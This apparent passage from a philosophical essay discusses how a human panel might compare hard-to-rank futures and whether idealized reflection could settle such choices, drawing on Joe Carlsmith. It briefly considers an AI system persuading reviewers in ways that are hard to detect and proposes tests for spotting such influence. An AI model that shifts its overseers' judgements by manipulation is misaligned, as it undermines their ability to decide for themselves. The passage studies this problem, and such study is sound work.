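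The panel can also wait before approving an irreversible plan. A reviewer who moves from 50 to 63 after a briefing and is back near 52 ten months later should not have approved the plan that day. The fading doesn't prove manipulation, because people also forget good reasons. But if the members reread the same facts after ten months and are still undecided, something other than the facts had moved them.

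Persuasion is easiest to detect when the comparison is hard because of ignorance, since there is a fact about which future is better and some of the claims can be checked. If the futures are incomparable, a reviewer whom an AI system convinces that A is better is mistaken, but no experiment will reveal the mistake. If "flourishing" is vague, a reviewer who comes to give closeness a weight of 1.5 has replaced one admissible meaning with another and isn't mistaken about anything. Parity is the most awkward case because a reviewer may finish the conversation committed to B, which Chang's theory permits, and no one, including her, may be able to tell whether the commitment was hers or the system's.

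### Whether ideal reflection would settle everything

Some philosophers would object that this gives the panel's present confusion too much weight. On a popular view in metaethics, what is valuable for a person depends on what she would value with full information, plenty of time and no bias. On this view, a comparison is hard only until someone works out what the reviewer would say under those conditions. A sufficiently capable AI system could predict that and act on it, and the panel would be a temporary substitute.

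The view is attractive because it explains how a person can be wrong about her own values, and because it matches what people do when they ask themselves what they would think if they were calmer or knew more. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has long been drawn to it but doubts that it can give an authoritative answer.

Someone with full information might not be much like us. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose favourite world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirrored machines. This version thinks the machines compute something that matters enormously, but can't explain it to the present Carlsmith, who would be tempted to choose a world of happy puppies instead. By definition, Carlsmith would agree with this version if he became it, but he can't tell whether it has seen something precious or has gone badly wrong. An ideal panel could likewise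 dismiss both A and B and recommend something that the real panel finds meaningless.

A reviewer's preference after learning everything may also depend on how they learn it. Carlsmith describes a novel that contains no falsehoods and reliably turns its readers into egoists. It is not obvious whether an ideal version of an altruist would have read it. Similarly, a reviewer who first spent fifty years sharing memories and then studied the history of private life might end up preferring B, while one who did these in the opposite order might prefer A, even though both would end up knowing everything.

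Information alone may not be enough even without this problem. If we can't work out how much closeness matters from everything we now know about it, it is hard to see how learning the rest would help. Besides facts, the ideal reviewer needs a procedure for weighing her values, and somebody has to choose it. If the actual reviewer chooses it, she may be as torn about procedures as she is about A and B. If the ideal reviewer chooses it, the answer is circular and the test is too easy to pass, since someone brainwashed by a cult will usually approve of the process that made her a member.

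Finally, the reflection has to stop at some point. Suppose ten copies of a reviewer think about A and B for a thousand years and check each other's reasoning. A hundred copies might have caught a mistake that the ten missed, and a thousand might have caught another.

The usual reply is that all reasonable procedures might lead to the same answer. Carlsmith accepts that they might, and that even partial agreement is useful. He doubts, for instance, that many of his ideal selves would want to devote the world's resources to eating bricks. This applies the method of surviving verdicts to forms of reflection instead of sharpenings. An AI system could simulate many ideal panels, reject the plans that none of them would accept, and show the real panel where the ideal panels disagree. Another reply is to proceed in small steps. The panel first spends a year in which nobody is tired, frightened or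 short of information, and its members then decide together what to improve next. This seems sensible for a long time, because the first improvements are obvious, but later steps will raise the same questions that divide the members, such as whether an improved reviewer should have shared memories with others.

Carlsmith concludes that ideal versions of ourselves are better thought of as advisers than as judges. We can consult them and often defer to them, but we still have to decide which of them to listen to. On that view, if every plausible ideal panel is forecast to choose A+ over B, the real panel has a strong reason to approve A+. If half are forecast to choose A+ and half B, the real panel has to choose for itself.
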